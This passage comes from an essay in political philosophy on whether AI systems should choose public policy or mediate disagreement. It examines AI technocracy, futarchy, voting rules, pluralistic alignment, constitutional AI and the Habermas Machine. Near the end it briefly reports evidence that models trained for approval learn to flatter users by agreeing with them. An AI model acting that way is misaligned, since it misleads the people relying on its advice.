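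If all three premises are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra didn't believe that the AI of 2020 satisfied the third, and he says readers can consider his paper "null and void" until some system does. He wants to know what would be wrong with the arrangement if it worked, so he imagines a *magical decision box* of unknown origin, which accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, it achieves the goals far better than human experts, but nobody can discover how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it.

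Sætra considers five objections. Two are that people need politics in order to flourish, and that they won't accept a government they have no part in. He replies that they would still debate what a good society is, and that more of them might join in if they didn't have to master the details of policy. The third is that machines lack morality and so shouldn't make decisions that affect human welfare. He answers that this would also rule out brake assistance in cars. The fourth is that the machine's reasoning would be opaque. He replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they can't follow, and that they can judge both by results. The fifth is that nobody would be accountable for what the machine did, but he thinks a human council or the manufacturer could be. He also says that people must keep democratic control of the society's values, that somebody must watch for bias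 and other unintended effects, and that humans must be able to take over in a crisis. He notes that Covid-19 disrupted many models that had learned from normal behavior.

The harder problem is his first premise, which assumes that a society has a set of fundamental values for politics to find. One of Sætra's examples is a system of traffic lights and speed limits that optimizes the flow of traffic while minimizing casualties. A city could prevent nearly all deaths on its roads by holding every car to walking pace. Any higher speed limit saves time but causes more injuries, and the system can't choose one until somebody decides how much injury to accept for the time saved. Sætra comes close to this point when he says that the best response to a pandemic would depend on "a society's tolerance for risks" weighed against economic costs. But people in the same society tolerate different levels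 of risk, and they argued bitterly about this in 2020.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson designed a form of government that would require politicians to state how much of one goal they would trade for another. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with gross domestic product and adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect the measure, and a proposal would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise national welfare. Hanson published a full version of the argument in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013.

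Suppose somebody proposes a carbon tax. Traders can buy one contract that pays according to the welfare index in ten years if the tax passes, and another that pays the same way if it fails. The organizers cancel all bets on whichever outcome doesn't happen and return the money. If the first contract trades at 112 and the second at 108, traders on the whole expect the tax to raise the index by four points, and the tax becomes law.

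Hanson trusts such markets because people who know little either keep out or lose their money. He points out that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, and that betting markets at Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. Anyone could check those results soon afterward, and national welfare in ten years is much harder to predict. But that is a doubt about futarchy's means. Futarchy is more explicit about ends than any existing democracy, because an index can't include both leisure and health without a number that weighs one against the other.

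Legislators would probably foresee which policies each version of the index would produce. A member from a coal district might expect the carbon tax to pass if the environment made up 10 percent of the index and to fail at 5 percent. She would then argue for 5 percent, whatever she thought about nature, so the vote on values would partly be a vote on the carbon tax. Legislators already bargain like this, so the problem isn't unique to futarchy. But under futarchy they would continue their policy disputes by arguing over the index's weights, and they would have to choose a single environmental weight for farming, transport and energy together.

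### Citizens in the driver's seat

The philosopher Thomas Christiano arrived at a similar division of labor by thinking about human experts. Governing takes specialized knowledge, but most people have jobs and families to attend to, a problem that goes back to Plato. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015) restates his solution: if citizens choose society's aims and everybody else in the system faithfully pursues them, then citizens are "in the driver's seat" and can be there as equals.

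He assigns citizens the aims because people have no shared public standard of moral expertise. Some individuals may well be wiser than others, but citizens disagree about who they are, and any official list would favor some people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy adds that everyday life gives people a deep understanding of their values and interests, but not of tax law.

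Christiano asks more of citizens than Sætra does. Their aims must be "reasonably determinate", and they have to choose "trade-off schedules" for cases where the aims conflict and decide what constraints society must respect while pursuing those aims. Voters don't have to do anything like this in any existing election.

Christiano at first thought it was enough that experts were in fact pursuing the citizens' aims. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that this was an unattractive picture of democracy, since citizens would choose their aims and then never learn whether anybody was pursuing them. He now thinks citizens need "reasonable confidence" that the experts are doing so, and a way to respond if they lose it. They don't have to check the science themselves, because parties and interest groups employ people who understand it well enough to spot serious errors and have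 reasons to publicize their rivals' mistakes. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) compares this with relying on doctors and mechanics. He also argues that badly informed voters have often used power well, citing the economic historian Gavin Wright's finding that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to improve the fortunes of Black Southerners and poor whites.

The magical decision box would meet Christiano's original standard but might fail the revised one. Economists who work for an opposition party can criticize the finance ministry's tax model because they know how to build one. If nobody understands the box, these economists can only wait for results, which may take years to appear and may have other causes. A government could restore some of the competition that Christiano relies on by commissioning several systems from rival builders and comparing their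 advice, but somebody would have to decide which system to believe when they disagreed.

### Taking decisions away from politicians

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) argues that a government can become more democratic by removing some decisions from elected politicians. He uses "depoliticizing" more narrowly than most critics of technocracy do, to mean reducing politicians' direct control over a decision. The public may go on arguing about the decision as fiercely as before.

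One of Pettit's reasons is that nobody should judge their own case. Politicians who draw electoral boundaries have an interest in the result, so many countries give the task to a commission. Another reason is that elections can reward politicians who appeal to anger. As governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis kept criminal sentences relatively light, and the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. But in the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush drew attention to a terrible crime by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough, which made Dukakis look soft on crime. Pettit thinks politicians everywhere learned from this never to let a rival seem more horrified by crime. He proposes that a commission of experts and ordinary people set sentencing guidelines, with parliament keeping ultimate control.

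Pettit can call this democratic because he thinks the purpose of democracy is to give power to the reasons that citizens accept as relevant in public debate. Elections bring forward policies that those reasons support. Citizens must also be able to challenge policies that those reasons don't support, much as an editor can reject or amend what an author submits. The courts, tribunals and ombudsmen who hear these challenges must be independent of the politicians who made the policies.

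A machine doesn't have to seek re-election, which could make it well suited to such work. But Pettit's commissions must justify themselves in public, and he admits that in "most cases, perhaps" people disagree about how much weight the shared reasons deserve. He suggests that they could settle those cases by a majority vote among representatives, an impartial committee or even a lottery, all of which are ways to choose *w* rather than calculate it.

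Pettit's sentencing commission also shows how easily a dispute about ends can be overlooked. The commission would judge sentences by their total good and bad effects on the community. Someone who believes that a violent offender deserves prison, even if community service would prevent just as much crime, disagrees with Pettit about what punishment is for. But he attributes the demand for harsher sentences to passion.

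Pettit's "outstanding example" of a decision politicians should give up is setting interest rates. A government facing an election is tempted to cut them, because new jobs may come before the vote and higher prices after it. An independent central bank can resist that temptation. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and that their growth and employment were no worse. A comparison of so few countries can't show that independence caused the lower inflation, since public dislike of inflation might have led to both.

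Britain has divided ends from means in monetary policy since 1997. The government sets the target for inflation, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to reach it. The division is less clear in the eurozone. The treaties make price stability the main aim, but the European Central Bank decided for itself what that meant, first choosing inflation below 2 percent and then, in 2021, a target of 2 percent. In both places, the means also affect some people differently from others, since higher rates help savers and hurt families with large mortgages.

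Central banks are good evidence that a democracy can delegate the choice of means to a goal for decades. They pursue a goal that most people share, and the public can check their success every month in the inflation figures. Defenders of AI rule would need to find the same conditions in housing, schools or policing before treating central banks as a precedent there.

### Stable goals and recurring situations

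König and Wenzelburger try to say in general where those conditions hold. One obstacle they see is the lack of an agreed record of good political decisions. Another is that even when everyone shares a goal, it's often hard to tell whether a policy achieved it. Robberies may fall for reasons unrelated to the policy. Voters who dislike the governing party may refuse to credit it with an improvement. A popular decision may look bad 20 years later, either because side effects have emerged or because people's views on the subject have changed, as they have on gender roles.

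Major political decisions also rarely recur. A bank can learn from thousands of similar loans, but a finance minister in a crisis can study only a handful of earlier crises, each in different circumstances.

König and Wenzelburger conclude that algorithms suit political decisions only where objectives are fairly clear and stable and similar situations keep recurring. Abortion law doesn't meet the first condition, because people don't even agree on what the problem is. A plan to rescue employment in a financial crisis has a widely shared aim, but the situation is too unusual. The search for harmful side effects of medicines meets both conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration has tested a system that searches large numbers of reports for them. Some Danish municipalities use algorithms to predict where elderly people will need help. In 2018 New Zealand's government listed more than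 30 systems in its ministries and agencies, for purposes such as detecting tax fraud.

They say it would be "outright dangerous" to use machines above this level, where citizens in a democracy are finding out what their goals should be. A program can learn how to reach a goal that somebody has already given it.

Choosing the means also involves politics. Officials who buy a system still have to decide what it should optimize and how accurate it must be. Politicians may ignore findings that conflict with their ideology, or interfere with the data. Before Expo 2015, politicians in Milan partly interfered with an online dashboard of city data to make the city look better.

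The two conditions are a sensible test, but a decision that passes today may fail later because, as König and Wenzelburger acknowledge, settled issues can become political again. A program that has successfully pursued an agreed goal for ten years will go on reporting success after the agreement ends, so people have to notice the change by other means.

### The AI Economist

A system that learns in a simulation doesn't need a record of good decisions. Sætra's main example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in 2020. In their simulation, artificial workers gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn coins, while an AI planner sets the tax rates. The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, and the planner learned to cope even with workers who gamed its taxes. The planner reportedly improved the trade-off between equality and productivity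 by 16 percent over a well-known formula from economics.

Zheng and colleagues could call this an improvement only by combining the two goals, which they did by multiplying them. They measured productivity as the total number of coins. They based equality on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and scored it from 0 if one worker had everything to 1 if all had the same.

Multiplying has a real advantage over the weighted sum in the health ministry example. Nobody can change the ranking of policies by changing the units, since counting in cents instead of dollars would multiply every score by the same amount. But the choice is far from neutral. For four workers, some algebra shows that equality times productivity equals

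score = 2 × (poorest) + 4/3 × (second poorest) + 2/3 × (second richest) + 0 × (richest),

where each worker's name stands for the coins that worker has.

| Coins of the four workers | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 10, 20, 30, 1,000 | 1,060 | 0.06 | 67 |
| 15, 25, 35, 45 | 120 | 0.72 | 87 |

The richest worker can go from 140 coins to 1,000 without affecting the score, because the fall in equality exactly offsets the rise in the total. The planner would rank the last row above the other two. Some egalitarians would agree. Others would say that 860 extra coins for one worker, which leave nobody else worse off, must have some value.

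The researchers chose to multiply equality by productivity, which is unobjectionable in a simulation. If a finance ministry used the same formula, it would be deciding that the richest person's gains count for nothing, and few voters would guess this from a promise to improve both equality and productivity. A defender of the division of labor can reply that voters should choose the formula themselves. Whether they could depends on how people come to have ends.

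### How ends and means shape each other

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that anyone chooses ends first. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he described an official who has to move tenants out of condemned buildings. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction in the districts that receive them, and rely on persuasion. Ranking these aims wouldn't help him much, because he needs to know how much of one to sacrifice for a little more of another, and this changes with how much of each he already has. Lindblom thought people discover such preferences by comparing actual proposals, so they choose their values and policies together.

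If he was right, an instruction given in advance can misrepresent the person who gives it. A voter might tell the health ministry that *w* should be 0.7, then look at the three plans and prefer Y, the compromise, even though an optimizer that followed her instruction would choose X.

Most goals are also too vague to optimize. Suppose voters ask for short waits. Under one plan, nine patients in ten wait two weeks and the tenth waits a year, for an average of seven weeks. Under another, everybody waits eight weeks. The first plan has a shorter average wait but a much longer maximum wait, and the voters haven't specified which measure they meant. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Henry Richardson argues that legislatures routinely hand vague aims to agencies. The agencies must make the aims specific, so they reason about ends whether or not anyone has authorized them to. He wants to extend public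 deliberation into the agencies, because citizens would otherwise be subject to officials' arbitrary power. If a programmer made the aims specific instead, citizens would be subject to the programmer's arbitrary power.

John Dewey made a more general argument in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), using a comic tale by Charles Lamb. In the tale, villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and they keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey remarked that this would not be absurd if ends had value entirely apart from the means of achieving them. Sensible people reconsider whether they want something when they learn what getting it involves.

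A defender of optimization can reasonably reply to Dewey that the villagers value their houses as well as pork, so a complete objective function would include both, and a competent optimizer would recommend an oven. But nobody can list beforehand everything they would mind losing, because people often find out that they care about something only when a proposal threatens it.

Citizens may also object to a method whose results they like. A ministry could shorten the wait for kidney transplants by letting patients buy kidneys from the poor. Even if every seller recovered fully and was glad of the money, many people would think the trade wrong, and a score based on waits and survival would not reflect their reason.

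### What the defenders can repair

Defenders can meet several of these difficulties by changing what citizens vote on. The simplest change is to let citizens, rather than analysts, set *w* by voting on the trade-offs. This works for a single weight if all voters prefer values closer to their own favorite, because the middle voter's choice then defeats any other in a majority vote. With three or more goals, majorities can prefer weighting A to B, B to C and C to A, and whoever arranges the ballot may then decide the result. Lindblom's difficulty would remain in either case, because voters would still be choosing weights before they saw plans.

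The machine could address that difficulty directly by offering a menu of good plans and describing their consequences, leaving citizens or their representatives to choose among them. If they could also reject the whole menu and ask for something else, the arrangement would resemble Habermas's pragmatistic model. But the machine would then be an adviser, and defenders of AI rule would have given it up for those decisions. Governments also make thousands of decisions a year, far more than any public could make by choosing from menus, and somebody must select the few plans that people see.

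Sætra expects an AI technocracy to keep updating its policies as preferences change. Frequent revision helps with Dewey's problem, since voters who dislike the consequences of their instructions can change the instructions. It helps less when a policy is hard to undo. A maternity ward that has closed and lost its staff won't reopen just because *w* has fallen to 0.4. And if the machine measured preferences and adjusted the policy by itself, citizens would get a new policy without having to persuade one another to support it.

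Constraints on means can deal with cases like the sale of kidneys. A legislature would ban the trade, and the optimizer would look for other ways to shorten waits. This works for prohibitions that people consider nearly absolute. It works less well for privacy or freedom of movement, because most people would give up a little of either to stop an epidemic, and lawmakers would again have to decide how much.

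These repairs answer most of the depoliticization objection when goals are few, measurable and stable. König and Wenzelburger already welcome algorithms in roughly those cases. In other cases, the repairs succeed mainly by bringing people back into the choice of means.

### The case for disobedient officials

Christiano and the defenders of AI rule agree that whoever carries out the citizens' decisions should do so faithfully. The law professor Michael Livermore rejects this in his 2025 essay for The Regulatory Review. He thinks liberal democracy depends on bureaucrats raising objections, judges blocking orders, and administrators demanding reasons or delaying. He thinks even an elected legislature should face such resistance. He writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". A perfectly obedient machine would therefore give more power to whoever controlled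 the government.

Livermore calls a system an *algocracy* when algorithms support institutions where people still argue and resist, and an *algoarchy* when that resistance is gone. Keeping humans in the loop doesn't prevent an algoarchy if they are isolated workers in cubicles who click "approve".

Livermore is more cautious in his examples than in his theory. Albania's government has announced that an AI avatar will choose the suppliers for all its public contracts, which are worth more than $1 billion a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible, because corruption in Albanian procurement is a recognized problem. But he adds that contracts can help a rising community gain a place in politics, and an algorithm might not distinguish that from an official's favor to a relative. He worries more about using AI in criminal sentencing, where prosecutors can respond to changing public views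 about severity, and in disability benefits, where a caseworker can respond to a claimant's experience.

Officials who resist orders can protect bad practices as well as good ones. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials across the American South used delay and obstruction to preserve it. A machine that carried out every order would have integrated the schools faster under the court's control, but it would have kept them segregated under the state governors' control. Livermore could reply that nobody knows in advance which orders will deserve resistance, so a society should preserve the capacity to resist and accept that it will sometimes protect bad practices. That reply is persuasive for orders to detain people, but much less so for orders to change the timing of traffic lights.

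Pettit's independent courts and tribunals would offer some resistance even to a government run by machines. But they usually act only after somebody has complained, and often after the harm is done. A caseworker who refuses to stop a sick man's payments can prevent the harm herself, and a government that replaced her with software would lose that protection even if it kept every court.

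## AI systems that combine or mediate conflicting values

Dividing ends from means requires citizens to settle on a ranking of ends before the AI system starts work. Some designers think the system could start while citizens still disagree. It could combine their rankings by a voting rule, act only on wishes they share, give different users different answers, or help opponents write something they can all accept. None of these designs assumes that the city resident and the farmer want the same weight *w*. But each needs a rule for handling their disagreement, and somebody has to choose that rule.

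### Voting over preferences

Suppose five patients rank the ministry's three plans. Three city residents prefer X to Y and Y to Z. Two villagers prefer Y to Z and Z to X. A program gives each plan two points for each first place and one for each second, so Y wins with 7 points to 6 for X and 2 for Z. If the ministry then withdraws Z, which nobody ranked first, X beats Y by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y.

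In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can escape every problem of this kind. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. It produces a consistent ranking for the group, whatever rankings the voters submit.
2. It puts one option above another if every voter does.
3. Its ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
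4. No single voter's ranking always prevails.

The points system breaks the third condition. Majority votes between pairs of plans satisfy it, but they break the first when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A designer has to decide which condition to give up, and the decision can change which plan wins on the same ballots.

Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to machines, so it doesn't show that an AI system would do worse than a legislature. It does rule out the claim that a program could simply report what the public wants. A designer can avoid the theorem by recording how strongly people prefer each plan, because the theorem covers only rankings. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and gives people a reason to exaggerate. Economists disputed a similar comparison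 in the debate over income weights in Circular A-4.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues tried having a machine design a rule for dividing a public fund. People with unequal endowments chose how much to contribute, the fund grew, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers began with three rules that reflect familiar political positions. Suppose that a rich player has 10 coins and contributes 6, a poor player has 2 coins and contributes both, and the fund grows from 8 coins to 12.

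| Rule | Basis for sharing the fund | Rich player gets back | Poor player gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6 | 6 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 9 | 3 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Players tried different rules in 10-round games. Under the strict egalitarian rule, their contributions fell over time. The researchers then trained an AI system to find a rule that most players would vote for. The rule it learned reduced the initial inequality, penalized players who contributed little, and won majority votes.

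The players didn't have to agree about justice first, and they could judge the rules after living under them, which answers Lindblom's point that people discover their preferences by comparing actual proposals. But a country can't test several tax systems as quickly as players can test rules in a game. The researchers had also decided to maximize majority approval. In a group with one rich player and several poor ones, a rule might win votes by taking from the rich player, but that wouldn't show she is wrong if she believes she has a right to whatever her coins earned.

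### Acting only where wishes converge

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The system would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wished to be. It would act only where these idealized wishes converged. Yudkowsky wanted it to be slow to approve an action and quick to heed objections, but nobody knows how to carry out the calculation it would need.

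This design requires people's idealized selves to agree before the system acts, though people don't have to agree now. It therefore comes close to accepting Berlin's view that machines can settle public questions once people share the same ends. If the city resident and the farmer learned everything about hospitals and still wanted different weights, the system would not change *w*. The ministry would still need a budget, and last year's would probably continue. If that budget favored city hospitals, the system's inaction would leave the farmer at a disadvantage.

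A different problem arises where the idealized wishes do converge, because officials could then tell a protesting farmer that a wiser version of her had already consented. Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* against rulers who coerce people in the name of their "real" selves. A defender can reply that a faithful prediction would include any wish the farmer had to decide for herself. That may be true, but she would have to trust the AI system to have identified that wish.

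### Pluralistic alignment and public constitutions

Researchers use *alignment* to mean making an AI system behave according to human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this definition doesn't specify whose values count. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent while serving one group's goals at another's expense, so LaCroix would ask whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

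*Pluralistic alignment* is meant to preserve the differences between people instead of averaging them away. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024, which Kazeev and Phan (2026) summarize in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the ministry should adopt plan X. An *Overton* pluralist model gives the range of reasonable answers. A *distributional* model matches the spread of opinion in a population, so if 60 percent of people favor X, it recommends X 60 percent of the time. A *steerable* model adopts a perspective on request, such as the farmer's.

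All three suit a chatbot, because it can give different users different answers. The ministry needs one plan for everybody, and a system that recommended X six times out of ten would just be a lottery. Somebody must also decide which answers are reasonable, whose opinions to sample and which perspectives a model may adopt.

The public could help with these decisions. In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, in ordinary language and train a model to revise its answers to fit them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. They used Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote. Wichers observes in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that Polis highlights statements with support across groups and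 makes more divisive ones less visible. A constitution written this way will tend to omit the questions on which people most need a decision.

In the same year, OpenAI paid 10 teams to design ways for the public to take part in shaping AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they suggest that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

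Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that Constitutional AI and training on human ratings are methods of putting norms into a system and don't determine who chooses those norms. Either philosophers or the public could write a constitution, for example. Because reasonable people disagree, no developer can justify a model's norms by proving them correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap, which supporters of public participation hope to fill with a political justification.

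They also warn these supporters about an argument from Condorcet's jury theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But this assumes that the question has a correct answer, which supporters can't easily claim if they started by doubting whether one exists.

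### The Habermas Machine

Public argument can change an objective function, though slowly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a dispute over how the United States allocated donated kidneys. Critics asked whether the system treated the elderly unfairly and whether it accounted for how urgently each patient needed a transplant. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

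Mediation by machine might make such arguments quicker. Koster went on to work with the team that built the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
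2. A language model drafts possible group statements from their opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the best ones.
4. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those.

The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, but Arrow's theorem applies to it as it does to any other ranking rule. In an earlier system, the developers compared ways of combining predicted approval, including one that counted everyone equally and one that counted only the person who disagreed most. Choosing between these formulas also meant choosing between theories of fairness.

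In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus when their group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, but the machine used a small language model that is now badly out of date.

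The groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. Average agreement rose by about eight points, and in the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators seem to have produced similar convergence in the rounds they won, so the private back-and-forth may have mattered more than the AI.

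The team then ran an online assembly of 200 people that matched the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit didn't move. The participants received no expert testimony, only one another's opinions and the machine's statements.

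### Convergence as a measure of success

Wichers accepts that these results are impressive but objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. In her view, they decided that consensus was the goal of democracy "before anyone logged on." They also set the agenda, since a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Wichers notes that Habermas himself regarded a failure to agree as a possible and even legitimate outcome. She quotes Sætra, who had defended AI technocracy in principle, warning that the system could become "a consensus machine." He fears that people will examine its statements less critically if they think they are neutral.

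The machine maximizes approval of a statement, which isn't the same as agreement about the issue. Five people could all approve a statement that recorded where they differed. The designers make this reply themselves in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which Tessler wrote with several colleagues. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the sake of a discussion without necessarily believing them deeply. It can take the form of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. Yet in the 2024 study the designers also tested whether mediation left groups less divided, and they presented the fall in division as a benefit. Wichers is therefore right about how the designers judged their system, though she overstates what they trained it to do.

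The designers can also point to the weight given to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the criticisms. To calculate the weights, the researchers placed every text on a line from agreement to disagreement with a proposition. Such a line can't represent the objection of someone like the farm worker without papers, who might reject the question because it leaves him out. Despite the minority's added weight, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in only 20 to 26 percent.

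The designers say the statements are proposals, which people can revise or reject, and used that way the system doesn't rule anyone. The danger comes when a government treats a popular statement as a mandate, because a statement may win wide approval most easily by saying very little. The designers worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements. If everyone approved a sentence about balancing short waits with fair access, the ministry could set *w* at 0.7 or 0.3 and claim public support for either.

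Wichers prefers tools that leave politicians to choose a side and answer for it. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot that took more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions from voters. It helped the party find a sizable minority who doubted the consumption tax cut that other parties were promising. Team Mirai decided to represent them and won 11 seats. Even this chatbot had a list of blocked terms that restricted its answers on some issues.

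An AI mediator can also improve a conversation without narrowing the participants' differences. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial in which one person in each divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents state their views, though neither changed position on the policy they discussed. This result is closer to Mouffe's picture of adversaries than any result from the Habermas Machine.

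### A chatbot for radical disagreement

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, reject convergence as a goal for disputes over issues such as abortion. These *radical moral disagreements*, as they call them, persist even in good conditions for discussion. People's positions become part of their identity, the two sides may not trust the same evidence, and there is often no principled middle position.

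The researchers draw a different goal from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true or contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, arguing with it helps people understand why they hold their own view. People can gain all of these benefits without changing sides.

CONSIDER is a prototype chatbot for one person at a time. The user first picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A second agent writes a profile of an opponent, including the commitments the opponent won't give up. A third argues the opponent's side from this profile and tries to work out whether the dispute concerns facts or values. Other models then analyze the conversation. Fixing the profile in advance is meant to stop the chatbot from drifting toward the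 user's way of seeing the issue.

Nobody yet knows whether this works. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their discussion produced a list of risks, including that users might come to prefer it to arguing with people or become more entrenched. CONSIDER's final analysis also assesses the user's "epistemic humility", including how far they acknowledged uncertainty. That is a value judgment too, and an abolitionist certain that slavery was wrong might have scored badly. CONSIDER could prepare villagers and city residents to argue about *w*, but it wouldn't settle what *w* should be.

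### A floor beneath the disagreement

Kazeev and Phan think that aligning AI with the values people happen to hold is a mistake. They would train it to pursue competence, meaning success at the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits are constraints rather than weighted goals, so the system may not lie however much good the lie would do. If honesty were instead one weighted goal among several, a system might exaggerate the benefits of a medicine because hopeful patients are more likely to take it.

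Kazeev and Phan argue that people's preferences often undermine what they say they want. For example, users ask for accurate answers but reward flattering ones. Many common values also conflict with AI companies' public commitments. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and they say a model that reflected local opinion would have to accommodate this practice. They also object to coherent extrapolated volition because it still makes the right answer depend on what people would want.

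Critics might call this floor a Western product. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defense comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has an external test. We can check a claim against reality and a plan against its outcomes, whereas a survey of views on gender roles only measures what people think.

The four minimum standards are too weak to justify the examples given for them. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate and honest model would have to tell a parent in one of them about the evidence of harm, but it could still help the parent without breaking the law. To refuse, it would need a judgment about what adults owe children, which none of the four standards provides.

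Competence also needs a goal, and Kazeev and Phan accept that choosing between disputed goals is a legitimate value trade-off. Their floor would stop the ministry's system from inventing waiting times but would leave the choice of *w* open. They want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it, so the floor is less "non-negotiable" than they claim. Their proposal is compatible with most of the depoliticization objection because it limits how a machine may pursue an end and leaves much of the argument about ends to people.

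### Whether language models are optimizers

The objection is easiest to apply to a system with an explicit formula. A language model has no line of code that sets *w*, and it can produce an argument for 0.3 as easily as one for 0.7. Premise 1, that optimizing requires a ranking of outcomes, might therefore seem not to apply to it.

The training of a mediating AI system is harder to defend against the depoliticization objection. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then optimize the model for the raters' predicted approval. The raters' values enter through many separate judgments, and nobody has to write down a ranking of ends. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which a model learns to acknowledge every perspective, avoid offense and recommend compromise. A single moderate answer can then conceal that people's views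 form several clusters based on incompatible values.

If a model recommended plan Y every time the ministry asked, its advice would match a weight between about 0.42 and 0.54, even though nobody had chosen a weight. Neuman suggests testing for such leanings by swapping the identities of the groups in a dilemma, or giving them invented names, to see whether a model responds to their circumstances or to familiar labels. He also suggests comparing models before and after the later stages of training. But if the recommendation changed with the wording of the question, there would be no stable weight to find. Citizens would have less to dispute than if the ministry had published a formula with *w* at 0.7.

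Some AI systems acquire political leanings by accident. Wichers describes a working paper by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall, who asked five major chatbots for voting advice in the Japanese election. The chatbots consistently recommended the Communist Party to simulated voters with left-leaning views, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. AI systems could access the Communist Party's website and newspaper, but most major news outlets had blocked them. A developer who noticed this could give the other parties' material more influence, but would then have to decide how much. Neuman writes that reweighting a model "is itself an act of political philosophy."

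A model's ability to argue about ends may also help less than it first appears. Kazeev and Phan point to evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with their users. A minister who wanted *w* at 0.7 and a farmer who wanted it at 0.3 might each come away with excellent reasons for the number they already preferred. They would have argued with a machine instead of with each other, and the minister would still set the budget.

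## Value judgments inside technical policy models

The health ministry's choice depends on forecasts as well as on the weight *w*. Plan X's score of 90 on short waits depends on analysts' prediction of how many operations the extra surgeons would perform. Anyone who wants citizens to choose the ends and machines to choose the means has to assume that such predictions don't contain further choices about ends.

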